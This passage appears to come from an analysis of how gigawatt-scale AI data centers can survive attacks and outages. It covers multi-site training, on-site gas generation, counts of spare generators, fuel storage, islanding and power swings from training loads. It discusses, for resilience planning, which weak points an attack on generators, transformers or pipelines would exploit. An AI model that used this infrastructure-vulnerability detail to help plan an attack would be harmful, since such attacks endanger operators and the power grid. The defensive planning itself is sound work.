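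Sites owned by different companies can also share a weakness. *Our first data center security lesson in Israel*, by Magzimof, recounts how a single grid fault in Virginia in July 2024 caused about 1.5 GW of data centers to disconnect at once. The protective equipment at each site reacted to the fault in much the same way, so dozens of separate buildings affected the grid as one very large customer would. Magzimof suggests testing any backup plan by asking what would have to fail for every site to go down together. The test is sound, although his company, which builds AI data centers in Israel, has a commercial interest in the distributed kind it sells.

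### One training run over several campuses

A full duplicate of the example campus would cost another $35 billion, and no developer would leave it idle. A more practical plan is to divide the gigawatt among four 250 MW sites, all in use, so that losing one removes a quarter of the computing. With one spare at each site, the owner would need eight large transformers instead of five for a single campus. The four sites would also require more staff and land, but an attack on one yard could not reach the spares at the other three.

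Splitting a data center into several sites is easier than splitting a training run between them. *Agora* (2026) explains that standard training methods assume very fast links, identical chips and hardware that rarely fails. The chips process a batch of text together, work out how to adjust the model's parameters and combine their results before starting the next batch, so one slow link can keep every chip waiting.

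The usual solution is data parallelism, in which each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. Only the combined adjustments to the model have to travel between sites. NVIDIA tested this in 2025 by training a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips, half in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The two sites together ran at more than 96% of the speed of a single site. The test used only a few megawatts, well under 1% of the power of a gigawatt campus.

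Epoch AI has done the calculations for a much larger network, in which 23 sites with a total of 10 GW, joined by 4,800 km of fiber, train a model of 72 trillion parameters. Each batch takes about 5 seconds to process. Between batches, neighboring sites exchange about 1.15 million gigabits, which takes 0.19 seconds at 6 million gigabits per second. The signal's travel time adds 0.024 seconds. Communication therefore adds less than 5% to the processing time, which would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days.

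The network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the price of building the sites. At the same rates, a 1,500 km ring joining four sites would cost around $110 million. *GeoPipe* (2025) calls dedicated high-speed networks between data centers impractical, but it tested its alternative on only 64 chips at three data centers. Its claim may be true for a company that rents shared lines. The largest companies can afford their own fiber, and Microsoft laid more than 120,000 miles of it in a year.

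Spreading a training run across several sites doesn't make it harder to stop if every site has to keep up with the others. If 23 sites are each independently available 99% of the time and the run needs all of them, it can proceed only 79% of the time. To survive an attack on one site, the run has to be able to continue without it.

Researchers at Google designed a method that does this. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), each group of chips trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. At intervals, each group sends part of its copy to a coordinator, which combines whatever has arrived. Suppose three groups have moved a parameter from its shared value of 1.00 to 0.90, 0.94 and 0.95. The coordinator uses the average change, −0.07, to update the shared value. If a fourth group has lost power, the coordinator averages the other three. When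 the fourth group returns, it copies the current model and rejoins.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports simulations of clusters in which each chip fails about once a year. With 300,000 chips, somewhat fewer than Epoch AI's figures imply for a gigawatt, standard training that can continue on fewer chips after a failure spent 80% of its time on useful work. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups reached 96%. Models of up to 9 billion parameters scored about the same with either method. In a real test, the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary connections between data centers can provide.

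With this method and four equal sites, losing one would lengthen the rest of the run by about a third, so a run with 100 days left would take 133. The coordinator also needs protection, because every site depends on it to combine the results. It runs on ordinary processors, so a standby copy at another site would be cheap. The main doubt is whether the method works for the largest models, which have trillions of parameters, because the published tests used much smaller ones. Academic tests have used even smaller models. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes one model of 0.6 billion parameters trained on supercomputers in Finland, the United States and the Netherlands. The supercomputers could join late or drop out on a schedule.

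Companies already train some of their largest models across several sites. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* lists Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as examples. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also lists GPT-4.5, and gives xAI's Grok 3 as an example of single-site training. According to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, Microsoft linked its Atlanta campus to one in Wisconsin about 700 miles away. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the result as a network of sites supporting one job.

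But companies still train models at single sites. According to *GPT 6*, OpenAI's chief executive said in March 2026 that the company was training its next model at the first site in Abilene. Epoch AI expects most companies to prefer one large campus while they can find enough power for it, because long links between sites add points of failure and engineering work, and require permits in several states. Companies would probably split their sites to get electricity before they did so for security. Four campuses could then still share one utility's grid or one fiber route, which would give much less protection than four separately supplied and connected campuses.

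### Why serving users moves more easily

A company that answers users' questions with a finished model runs many copies of it. Each copy fits on a small group of chips, often within a single rack, and doesn't need to communicate with the other copies. If a site fails, software can send new requests to another site. The extra distance adds perhaps 20 to 50 milliseconds, which users would hardly notice. Most companies would already have the model stored at each site. If they had to send it, a 10-gigabit-per-second link could carry a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each (8,000 gigabits), in about 13 minutes.

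The other site still needs free chips. Without them, users wait longer or the company limits each user's requests. The site also needs software that can find services, move work and keep customers' data separate between locations. *ScaleAcross* (2026) lists these software requirements for training across several data centers.

Training is becoming more like this. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a very large run to go into generating practice data and letting the model attempt tasks, which separate sites can do with little communication. Suppose a developer has four equal sites and uses half of its chips for training and half to serve customers. If it lost one site to an attack, it could keep the same number of chips in training by halving the number that serve customers. The attack would cost the developer a lot of revenue but might hardly delay its next model.

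## Can a data center generate its own power?

A data center can generate all of its own electricity, and a few American ones already do. On-site generation lets the owner start operating without a grid connection and can remove the need for large power transformers. But a gigawatt of gas generators burns about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day, which normally comes through a pipeline run by another company. If the generators can also burn diesel, the owner could store a month of backup fuel for under 1% of the cost of the campus.

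### Why developers build power plants

Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* reports that a new data center in northern Virginia can wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026) puts the wait at three to seven years nationwide, while a data center takes one or two years to build.

On-site power costs more than grid power. Rabobank estimates $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour for on-site gas generation and $90 to $95 for grid power. A campus that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so generating on site would cost it $44 million to $660 million more per year. S&P Global reports a wider gap, with on-site power costing at least twice the usual rates for large customers.

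Developers accept this because the computing earns so much. Thomas estimates that an AI data center brings in $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the price of a power plant for a gigawatt of computing at about $5 billion. The revenue from opening six months earlier would cover that price.

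Choosing a power plant that can be built quickly can make it more or less vulnerable to attack. Developers in a hurry tend to use small generators because the largest turbines take the longest to get, and many small machines are harder to disable than a few large ones. But they also tend to leave rows of trailer-mounted generators in the open and store little fuel, since tanks and a second pipeline take time to build and bring in no revenue during normal operation. Pandey and colleagues report that some developers also leave out diesel backup to save money.

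### How much is actually running?

Thomas, who heads the research firm Cleanview, counts 59 American data centers that plan to generate their own power, with a total capacity of about 90 GW. Cleanview's earlier edition, *Bypassing the Grid*, counted 46 projects and 56 GW in February 2026.

| Stage in mid-2026 | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Announced only | 33 | 53.3 GW |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW |
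| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW |

Only about 2% of the planned capacity was running, and three-quarters of that was at xAI's two sites near Memphis. Some of the rest may never be built. Fermi America describes its Texas project, planned for up to 17 GW, as under construction, but Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that satellite images have shown no noticeable work there for months. It attributes this to the company having no tenant and being unable to raise the money without one.

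Equipment orders are better evidence than announcements. Holbrook and colleagues counted 75 GW of firm orders by September 2026, though some turbine buyers have no site yet. They expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of American computing by the end of the year. Thomas estimates 5 to 13 GW of generation by the end of 2027, and Rabobank cites an S&P forecast of 22 to 32 GW by 2030. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts 118 GW of data centers of every kind in the United States by 2030. The 59 projects could supply three-quarters of that if developers finished them all by then, which is very unlikely.

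### Which generators suit a campus?

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air and uses the hot gas to spin a shaft. Utilities usually buy heavy turbines of about 400 MW. Many small turbines are aeroderivatives, jet engines adapted to make electricity. Piston engines work like those in cars and trucks. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

The waiting times below come mostly from Rabobank and run from a firm order to commercial operation. Unit sizes come mainly from Thomas, Holbrook and colleagues, and Pandey and colleagues. The last two columns are general engineering judgments.

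| Type | Unit size | Order to operation | Fuel | Step-up transformer | Spacing units apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy gas turbine | About 400 MW | 3 to 7 years | Gas, sometimes diesel too | A large one each | Hard |
| Small gas turbine | 5 to 60 MW | 1 to 3 years | Gas, often diesel too | Small | Easy |
| Piston engine | 0.5 to 20 MW | 1 to 2 years | Gas, diesel or both | Small, often shared | Easy, unless many share a hall |
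| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | From 3 months | Gas | Small, shared | Easy |
| Battery | 2 MW for 2 hours | 1 to 3 years, with solar | Needs charging | Small, shared | Easy |
| Solar farm | Any | 1.5 to 3 years | None | Small, plus a large one if far away | Already spread out |
| Small reactor | Up to 300 MW | 2030s | Uranium | Usually a large one | Hard |

The transformer column matters most for recovery after an attack. A 400 MW turbine needs a generator step-up transformer of more than 400 MVA, which takes almost three years on average to arrive. A 50 MW turbine can feed the example campus's own 34.5 kV network through a transformer of about 60 MVA. The power doesn't have to reach 345 kV, so the campus could run without any large power transformers. Holbrook and colleagues warn that smaller transformers and switchgear are scarce too, and that a finished generator is useless without them. But this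 smaller equipment is easier to move and to keep as spares.

Fuel cells have the shortest advertised wait, about 90 days, but only for buyers near the front of the queue. Bloom Energy makes nearly all of these fuel cells. According to Thomas, the company can produce about 1 GW a year and aims for 2 GW by the end of 2026. Holbrook and colleagues count 3.8 GW of orders.

Solar power needs no fuel, and no single strike could destroy much of a large solar farm, but solar takes far more land than gas. In *Off-Grid Data Centers*, a report by the law firm Troutman, the investor Peter Perri says that a 1 GW gas plant fits on 40 acres (16 hectares) while 1 GW of solar panels needs about 5,000 acres. Panels produce perhaps a quarter of their maximum on average, so supplying a steady gigawatt would take about 20,000 acres (80 square kilometers), plus storage for the night. Meta's planned plant in Bowling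 Green, Ohio, includes 176 battery containers that hold 678 megawatt-hours in total, according to Thomas. Supplying a gigawatt through 14 hours of darkness would take about 3,600 of these containers.

A reactor offers the best protection against a blockade or a broken pipeline because it runs so long between refuelings. But Rabobank expects less than 2 GW of small reactors nationwide before 2033.

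### How many spare generators does a gigawatt need?

Suppose the example campus needs twenty 50 MW generators running, and each is available 95% of the time, independently of the others. If the owner installs *n* generators, the chance that exactly *k* are unavailable is C(*n*, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* units from *n*.

With 22 units installed, the campus meets its full load if no more than two are out. The chances of zero, one or two being out are 32.4%, 37.5% and 20.7%, which add up to about 90.5%.

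| Generators installed | Total capacity | Chance of meeting full load | Hours a year below full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 MW | 36% | 5,600 |
| 22 | 1,100 MW | 90.5% | 830 |
| 24 | 1,200 MW | 99.4% | 52 |
| 26 | 1,300 MW | 99.98% | 2 |

The American grid has averaged 99.93% reliability over ten years, according to Pandey and colleagues, so 26 generators would match it in theory. That result depends heavily on the assumption that each generator is available 95% of the time. Perri puts the reliability of a typical power plant at around 90%, and at that rate 24 generators would meet the full load only 91% of the time.

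Without spares, the campus would usually be short by only one or two generators, but on average it would lack 5% of its power. If a fully idle month wastes $500 million of chips, as estimated earlier, that shortage wastes about $300 million a year. Four extra generators at $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt would cost $340 million to $400 million and pay for themselves in a little over a year.

Large generators need more spare capacity than small ones for the same reliability. Three 400 MW turbines can supply 1,200 MW, but if each is available 95% of the time, all three are available at once only 86% of the time. Adding a fourth raises installed capacity to 1,600 MW and the chance of meeting full load to 98.6%, which is still lower than with the 24 small generators.

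A plant made up of small units needs more maintenance. Pandey and colleagues calculate that a 2 GW plant would need 500 piston engines of about 5 MW each. If each engine needs minor servicing every 2,000 hours, crews would have to do almost 40 services a week.

### What one explosion would remove

The same arithmetic applies when an attack destroys a generator. A campus with 24 small generators would have 23 left, which could carry the full load 97% of the time. A campus with four heavy turbines would have three left, which could carry the full load 86% of the time, and it might wait years for a replacement.

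This advantage depends on keeping the generators apart. OpenAI's Frontier campus in Texas will have 620 piston engines in ten blocks, according to Thomas. Each block averages 258 MW, so a fire that spread through one would remove more power than losing one medium-sized turbine. The other nine blocks should still be able to supply the campus, because they can produce 2.3 GW, and 1.4 GW of computing should need about 2.1 GW at most, using Pandey and colleagues' allowance for cooling.

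Spacing the generators apart costs little at a rural site. Giving each of the 24 generators in the example its own hectare would take 24 hectares, compared with 16 for Perri's compact gas plant. The owner would have to buy more cable and pipe, and would want valves that can close off a damaged section of pipe while gas reaches the other generators by another route.

Generators that are spaced apart can still fail together. On July 16, 2026, an off-grid data center in Sterling, Virginia, lost its main power source and ran its backup diesel generators for almost 24 hours, its owner, Vantage, confirmed in Northern Virginia Magazine's *Sterling Resident Says Data Center’s Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*. The site has eight 16.5 MW gas turbines, according to Cleanview's *Vantage VA2*. If each turbine were independently out of service 5% of the time, the chance of all eight being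 out at once would be about one in 25 billion. The outage almost certainly had a shared cause, such as a problem with the fuel, controls or switchgear. Neither Vantage nor the state regulator gave a cause in the published accounts.

The diesels kept the site powered because they were a different kind of machine and ran on a different fuel. Neighbors complained about the noise and fumes, and a county supervisor proposed looking for ways to regulate backup generators. Strict limits on running time would make stored diesel less useful in a long emergency.

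### Gas is a new outside dependence

A gigawatt campus powered by piston engines burns about 200 million cubic feet (5.6 million cubic meters) of gas a day. The engines need about 8,500 British thermal units (BTU) of gas per kilowatt-hour, the middle of the range Rabobank uses. The campus uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, which takes 204 billion BTU of gas, at about 1,030 BTU per cubic foot. A contract that Holbrook and colleagues describe provides gas at the same rate, with 150 million cubic feet a day for about 750 MW of engines.

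Compressor stations every 80 to 160 kilometers push the gas along the pipeline. A pipe 30 kilometers long and 60 centimeters wide, at 60 times atmospheric pressure, holds about two hours' supply for the example campus. If the flow stopped, the generators could use perhaps half of that gas before the pressure fell too low.

Crews can usually replace a damaged section of pipe in days or weeks, much less time than it takes to replace a large transformer, but reopening the line can take longer. After a gas pipeline ruptured near Coolidge, Arizona, in August 2021, it stayed closed until February 2023 while the operator and federal regulators checked the rest of it. Because the rupture was an accident, it raised doubts about the condition of the whole pipe. After an attack, the cause would be obvious, and the government would have a strong reason to allow a quick restart.

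The gas has to enter the pipeline first, and a whole region can run short, as Texas did during a severe freeze in February 2021. Wells and processing plants froze just as homes needed more heat. Power plants shut down because their equipment froze or they ran low on gas, and the grid operator cut off millions of customers to prevent a total collapse of the grid. Some of those cuts hit gas facilities that needed electricity, which reduced the gas supply further.

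A joint inquiry by NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate gas pipelines and power lines, found that gas-fired units made up 58% of the generating units with unplanned outages or reductions. Freezing caused 44% of the failures and fuel problems caused 31%, mostly problems with gas. In Troutman's report, Haynes Strader, an executive at the data center developer Skybox, blames a lack of wind and solar power and conventional plants' lack of electricity. The inquiry's figures don't support treating wind and solar as the main cause. Strader's claim that Texas has since changed its rules to treat power plants as critical infrastructure is better supported.

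Well-maintained generators on a campus would not have prevented a shortage like this. During the freeze, Texas regulators gave homes the first claim on gas, followed by power plants that served homes. An off-grid AI campus serves no homes, so it would probably come after both. Holbrook and colleagues distinguish firm contracts, which reserve space in a pipeline, from interruptible ones, which the pipeline company can cut when space runs short. A firm contract helps in ordinary cold weather, but not when too little gas is being produced.

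### Project Jupiter's missing kilometer

Failure to get a permit can also block the fuel supply. Project Jupiter, a campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI in southern New Mexico, plans to use 2.45 GW of fuel cells. The developers first proposed gas turbines but changed the design partly because of local opposition to the pollution. The fuel cells need gas from a new 17-mile pipeline that would cost $60 million, but the state land commissioner rejected an application for the pipeline, according to KANW's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026).

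The federal government approved the 16 miles of the pipeline that cross federal land after a 14-day environmental review (Bureau of Land Management, *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline*). The pipeline company also needed to cross 0.6 miles of state land. The state land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission for the second time on July 14, 2026 (New Mexico State Land Office, *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard Again Denies Request*, 2026). In her letter, she cited the burden on water and the emissions from the fuel cells (Bowling, *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline*, 2026).

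Oracle said that month that the project was on schedule. But the pipeline missed its contractual start date of August 15, and the company moved the date to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May, eight or nine months late, and don't expect enough for the full 2.45 GW until mid-2028. The state's supreme court removed one obstacle in September when it lifted its stay on the campus's air permit (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). The pipeline still needed FERC's approval, and in October the state's attorney general called the commission's review "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*).

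Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* treats the refusal and the Virginia outage as signs that off-grid power may be slower and less reliable than its supporters hoped. The two cases have different remedies, because the Virginia site already had a backup that worked, while a campus still waiting for its first pipeline has no backup unless trucks can bring fuel.

### How many days of fuel can a campus store?

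Diesel is the simplest fuel to store. A large generator makes about 3.7 kilowatt-hours from a liter, so a gigawatt campus would burn 6.5 million liters a day. Delivering that much by road would take about 190 tanker trucks a day, or one every seven or eight minutes.

A week's supply of fuel is 45.5 million liters, which fits in one tank 15 meters high and 62 meters across. At $1 a liter, it would cost about $46 million. A month's supply would need four or five tanks that size and about $200 million of fuel. The fuel and tanks together would cost less than 1% of the example campus's $35 billion. The owner should put the tanks far apart, because one burning tank can ignite the next, and build walls around them to contain a spill.

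The generators also have to be able to run on diesel. Many small turbines can switch between diesel and gas, but most gas piston engines and all of Bloom's fuel cells can't. An owner who chose either would have to buy separate diesel generators or store natural gas as a liquid.

Natural gas cooled to about −160 °C becomes liquefied natural gas (LNG), which takes up a six-hundredth of the space. One day's supply for the campus would then fit in about 9,400 cubic meters. American gas utilities already store LNG for cold days, often in tanks that hold about a billion cubic feet of gas, or five days' supply for a gigawatt campus. A small plant that liquefies 10 million cubic feet a day would need 100 days to refill such a tank.

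Batteries can't replace either fuel for long. They typically store enough energy for two to four hours, according to Pandey and colleagues. Running the campus for a full day would take about 6,200 battery containers like the ones planned in Ohio.

Any of these reserves lasts longer if the owner shuts down part of the computing. At a quarter of its usual power, the campus could run for four weeks on one week's fuel. That would be long enough for most pipeline repairs, and the developer could keep its most important training run going.

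### Bringing in generators after an attack

Portable generators could also replace a lost grid connection. GE Vernova says it can install its 35 MW trailer-mounted turbine in 14 days, according to Thomas. xAI began bringing truck-mounted generators to Memphis in June 2024 and switched on its first chips there by early September. A campus that had lost all its large transformers could use the same method to restart within a few months, instead of waiting more than a year for replacements.

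A data center campus would need 29 of GE Vernova's trailer-mounted generators to supply a gigawatt, about 8% of the more than 350 the company has shipped worldwide. Few rental companies are likely to have that many idle, so the owner would have to reserve them in advance. The campus would also need a gas connection and places to plug the generators into its 34.5 kV network. Crews can build both cheaply while the rest of the campus is under construction.

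## Can a data center cut itself off from the grid and keep running?

A gigawatt campus can leave the grid and keep running if it has enough generation of its own and batteries that respond within a fraction of a second. In July 2026, nearly 3.9 GW of data centers switched to their own generators at once, according to PJM (2026), which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. AI training makes the switch harder because thousands of chips raise and lower their power use together, and a small power system has little capacity to absorb these swings. Rack batteries that smooth them would cost less than 1% as much as the campus.

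### Four arrangements

Islanding means running a campus on its own generation while it is electrically separate from the grid. Developers also call sites with no grid connection "islanded", but Holbrook and colleagues treat islanding as a state that a connected campus can enter and leave. The failures a campus can survive depend on how its owner has combined grid power with on-site generation.

| Arrangement | If the grid fails | If the on-site generators fail |
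|---|---|---|
| Grid, with backup generators | Runs on stored fuel, up to the generators' capacity | No effect while the grid works |
| Grid and on-site plant together | Separates and runs what the plant can supply | Runs on the grid, up to its import limit |
| On-site plant, with the grid as backup | Little effect | Runs only what the grid connection can supply |
| No grid connection | No effect | Stops, unless it has separate backup generators |

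The sizes of the on-site power plant and the grid connection matter as much as their arrangement. Holbrook and colleagues compare several 1,000 MW data centers. One has 250 MW of its own generation and can import 1,000 MW, so it would have to shut down three-quarters of its load if the grid failed. Another has 1,200 MW of generation but can import only 250 MW. It would hardly be affected by a grid failure but would lose three-quarters of its load if its power plant stopped.

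Backup generators are hard to justify by ordinary outages alone. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) puts the reliability of a good grid connection at 99.9% to 99.99%, and says that generators and batteries raise it to 99.999%. The generators cost about $1 million per megawatt, or $1 billion for the example campus. At 99.9%, the campus would be idle for about nine hours a year. If an idle month wastes $500 million, those hours waste only $6 million. Many of Meta's AI data centers have no backup generators.

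A long outage strengthens the case for diesel generators less than one might expect. Over 13 months without grid power, they would prevent $6.5 billion of idle computing but burn about $2.6 billion of diesel. The owner would break even on the generators if the chance of such an outage over the life of the campus were about 26%, compared with 2.4% for transformer shelters. If the owner has already bought a gas plant to open sooner, it can provide the same protection for much less money, because it needs only extra switchgear, controls and batteries to run without the grid.

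Meta designed a campus in Ohio to run without ever connecting to the grid. Some developers that plan to connect later expect 99% or 99.9% reliability on their own power, and a tenth of that downtime once they also have the grid. Microgrid Knowledge's *Data Center Executives Say Islanding Important* describes a Capgemini survey in which 86% of data center executives called islanding, or running disconnected from the grid, an important competitive advantage. Only 29% of operators had any on-site power, and some of those plants may be unable to run without the grid.

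### Leaving the grid, step by step

Suppose the example campus is running its own generators alongside the grid when the grid fails. The times below are typical for this kind of equipment.

1. Relays at the grid connection detect the failure in less than a tenth of a second. They have to ignore brief dips in voltage, such as those from lightning on a distant line, or the campus will leave the grid unnecessarily.
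2. Breakers open on every line to the grid, which takes about another twentieth of a second. If one stayed closed, the campus's generators would try to supply the surrounding region and would overload.
3. Batteries carry the computers and the cooling pumps, since liquid-cooled chips can overheat within a minute.
4. Generators take over from the batteries. Those already running can raise their output within seconds. Backup diesels need 10 to 15 seconds to start and perhaps a minute to take the full load. Small gas turbines need 5 to 8 minutes to ramp up, according to Holbrook and colleagues, which may be longer than the batteries last.
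5. If the generators can't supply everything, controls cut off some of the load in an order that the owner chose beforehand.
6. Once the grid is stable again, operators reconnect the campus.

Switching off some of the chips is awkward during AI training, because every chip in a job waits for the slowest one. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software called Dimmer that instead lowers the power limit of many chips a little. It averages power readings over seven seconds, and the servers then apply a new limit in less than a second. In one test, engineers cut the limit of a power supply unit by 22% and started a demanding job on the servers it supplied. Dimmer lowered the chips in the less important servers to their minimum permitted power limit, which reduced those servers' average power by about 7%.

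Software like this could help a campus make its fuel last, but it is too slow for the first second of a separation and too weak for a large shortage, so the owner also needs breakers that can disconnect whole halls. But disconnecting one hall can crash a training job that runs across all of them. The load then falls much further than the operators intended, and the generators suddenly produce too much power.

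Before reconnecting, operators have to match the campus's voltage and frequency to the grid's. If the campus runs at 60.05 Hz and the grid at 60 Hz, their voltage waves line up once every 20 seconds. An automatic relay closes the breaker only at that moment, which lasts about a second, because a badly timed connection could damage the generators. The campus can stay on its own power until the grid has settled.

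### Black start

If the separation fails, the whole campus may lose power. Restarting its power system from zero without help from the grid is called a black start. A stopped power plant needs electricity for its controls, fuel pumps and starter motors, so crews begin with a battery or a small diesel generator to start one larger machine. That machine energizes part of the campus's 34.5 kV network. Crews then switch on the cooling pumps, synchronize a second generator with the first, and keep adding load in small blocks, leaving the computers until last. A single 50 MW generator might accept 10 MW at a time.

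A prepared crew could probably restart a campus within a few hours. Spain's grid operator needed about 16 hours to restore its transmission network after the blackout of April 2025, but it had to coordinate power plants and lines across a whole country. Restart time also depends on the type of generator. Piston engines can start on compressed air or batteries, while the solid-oxide fuel cells that some AI campuses are buying run at several hundred degrees and need many hours to warm up from cold.

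### Why AI training is a hard load

Training chips use much less power whenever they pause to combine their results. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 MW while calculating and 7 MW during a pause. The drop takes milliseconds and happens every few seconds. If AI chips account for half of the example campus's 800 MW computing load and all drop by 80% together, the load falls by 320 MW, then jumps back when the next batch starts.

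Power plants can't follow changes this fast. NVIDIA says they can take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

The regular rhythm of the power draw is a separate problem because machines and power lines have natural frequencies at which small, repeated pushes build up, as they do on a playground swing. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, measured a large training job and found that most of the variation in power draw came between 0.2 and 3 times a second. Long transmission lines tend to resonate below once a second, neighboring generators at 1 to 2.5 times a second, and turbine shafts above 7 times a second. The main training rhythm is therefore more likely to disturb the lines and neighboring generators than to twist a shaft.

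Faster fluctuations can still reach the turbine shafts. At xAI's first site in Memphis, the load fluctuated by 10 to 20 MW several times a second and wore down the shafts, according to Holbrook and colleagues. The company responded by installing 150 MW of batteries. *OECD's AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* also reports that batteries, generators and cooling units have failed or worn out early. It is an AI-generated summary without figures, so the Memphis case is better evidence.

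It is less clear how much harm these swings can do far from their source. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused an oscillation of about 200 MW that spread across the eastern grid. Jensen and colleagues say it damaged generators hundreds of miles away, while Choukse and colleagues say it caused no serious disruption. A 320 MW swing from one campus would be larger. Researchers at Zhejiang University have found that someone could also cause such swings deliberately, so an owner shouldn't rely solely on software working as intended.

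### How fast the frequency falls

The spinning rotor of a generator stores energy like a flywheel. When the load exceeds the power that the turbines provide, the difference comes out of the rotors, and they slow down. The frequency of the electricity follows their speed, so it falls too. The swing equation gives the rate of change:

*df*/*dt* = *f*₀ × (*P*ₘ − *P*ₑ) / (2 × *H* × *S*)

Here *f*₀ is the normal frequency, *P*ₘ is the mechanical power going into the generators, and *P*ₑ is the electrical power the load draws. *S* is the generators' total rating in MVA. *H* is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the rotors' stored energy could supply power at that rating. The 2 appears because stored energy rises with the square of speed, so losing 2% of the energy lowers the speed by about 1%.

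Suppose the campus has 1,250 MVA of generators with an inertia constant of 4 seconds. Their rotors store 1,250 × 4 = 5,000 megajoules. If the load suddenly exceeds the supply by 300 MW, the frequency falls at 60 × 300 ÷ (2 × 5,000) = 1.8 Hz per second. A shortfall of that size could occur if six 50 MW generators fail, or if training resumes after an ordinary pause.

Falling at 1.8 Hz per second, the frequency reaches 59.3 Hz in about 0.4 seconds, and at that level the Texas grid starts disconnecting customers automatically. Turbines usually need several seconds to raise their output, so batteries have to fill the gap within a fraction of a second. The batteries don't need to store much energy, because supplying 300 MW for ten seconds takes 0.83 megawatt-hours, about a fifth of the capacity of one of the battery containers that Meta plans to use in Ohio. The owner would still need many containers,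 because each can deliver only a couple of megawatts.

The same shortfall would hardly matter on a large grid. With 500,000 MVA of similar generators, the frequency would fall 400 times more slowly.

### Remedies

Engineers can stop the chips' power draw from swinging or add equipment that absorbs the swings. The table lists tests from 2025 and 2026.

| Remedy | Test | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
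| Software that fills the pauses | Choukse and colleagues, on real chips | Raised power to as much as 100% of the chip's rating | Training up to 5% slower |
| Software that runs all the time | *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization*, on a large training cluster | Removed the training swings | Training up to 3% slower |
| Power floor built into the chip | Choukse and colleagues, simulated with real power data | Kept power at 90% of the chip's rating or above | 10.5% more energy |
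| Filter and battery for each rack | Jensen and colleagues, 10 kW prototype | Limited changes to 10% of rated power per second | $0.35 per watt |

The first three make the chips do useless work, or at least draw power, during the pauses. The always-on software has had the most realistic test, and an operator can add it without buying equipment. But a 3% slowdown on the example campus would waste up to $15 million of computing a month. The extra power use would also drain stored fuel faster when the campus is islanded. And if the software fails, the full power swing reaches the generators.

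Rack batteries avoid these problems. At $0.35 per watt, they would cost $280 million for 800 MW of computing, and would pay for themselves in about 19 months if the alternative were a 3% slowdown. Jensen and colleagues' prototype used 19% less energy than smoothing software, but they compared the two on an old two-chip server, so the figure may not apply to a modern campus. Using an aging model, they estimate that the batteries would last between ten and sixty years, because each power swing uses less than 1% of their capacity.

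An islanded campus would need slower changes than the prototype's 10 percent per second, which is 80 MW per second for an 800 MW load. If each of 25 gas turbines can change its output by 20 MW a minute, the top of the range that Jensen and colleagues give, together they can follow only about 8 MW per second. The batteries would have to spread a 320 MW drop over about 40 seconds, which takes less than 2 megawatt-hours of storage. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining rack storage with controls on the chips, so that the chips can handle the rare start or stop of a whole job.

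Larger batteries can also keep a data center's power system stable while it is disconnected from the grid. Most batteries connect through inverters that follow a voltage set by other machines. A grid-forming inverter creates its own voltage and frequency, so it can keep a system running after the last generator has stopped. In November 2021 the Hawaiian island of Kauai suddenly lost a generator that was supplying about 60% of its electricity, and the island's batteries made up the difference in time to prevent a blackout, though its grid carried only tens of megawatts.

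The closest example at a data center is even smaller. In Sparks, Nevada, Crusoe and the battery company Redwood Materials run a small data center on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. They reported 99.2% availability over seven months, which equals about 70 hours of downtime a year.

An island that runs only on batteries, solar panels or fuel cells may fail to disconnect its own short circuits. Breakers recognize a short circuit by its very high current, and these sources supply power through inverters, which limit the current. Engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their rated current, but inverters deliver only 1.2 to 2 times theirs, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

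A synchronous condenser, a large machine that spins without driving anything, adds both inertia and short-circuit current. If the example campus installed 500 MVA of condensers with flywheels and an inertia constant of 6 seconds, a 300 MW shortfall would make the frequency fall by 1.1 Hz per second instead of 1.8. The batteries would have more time to respond, but the campus would still need them.

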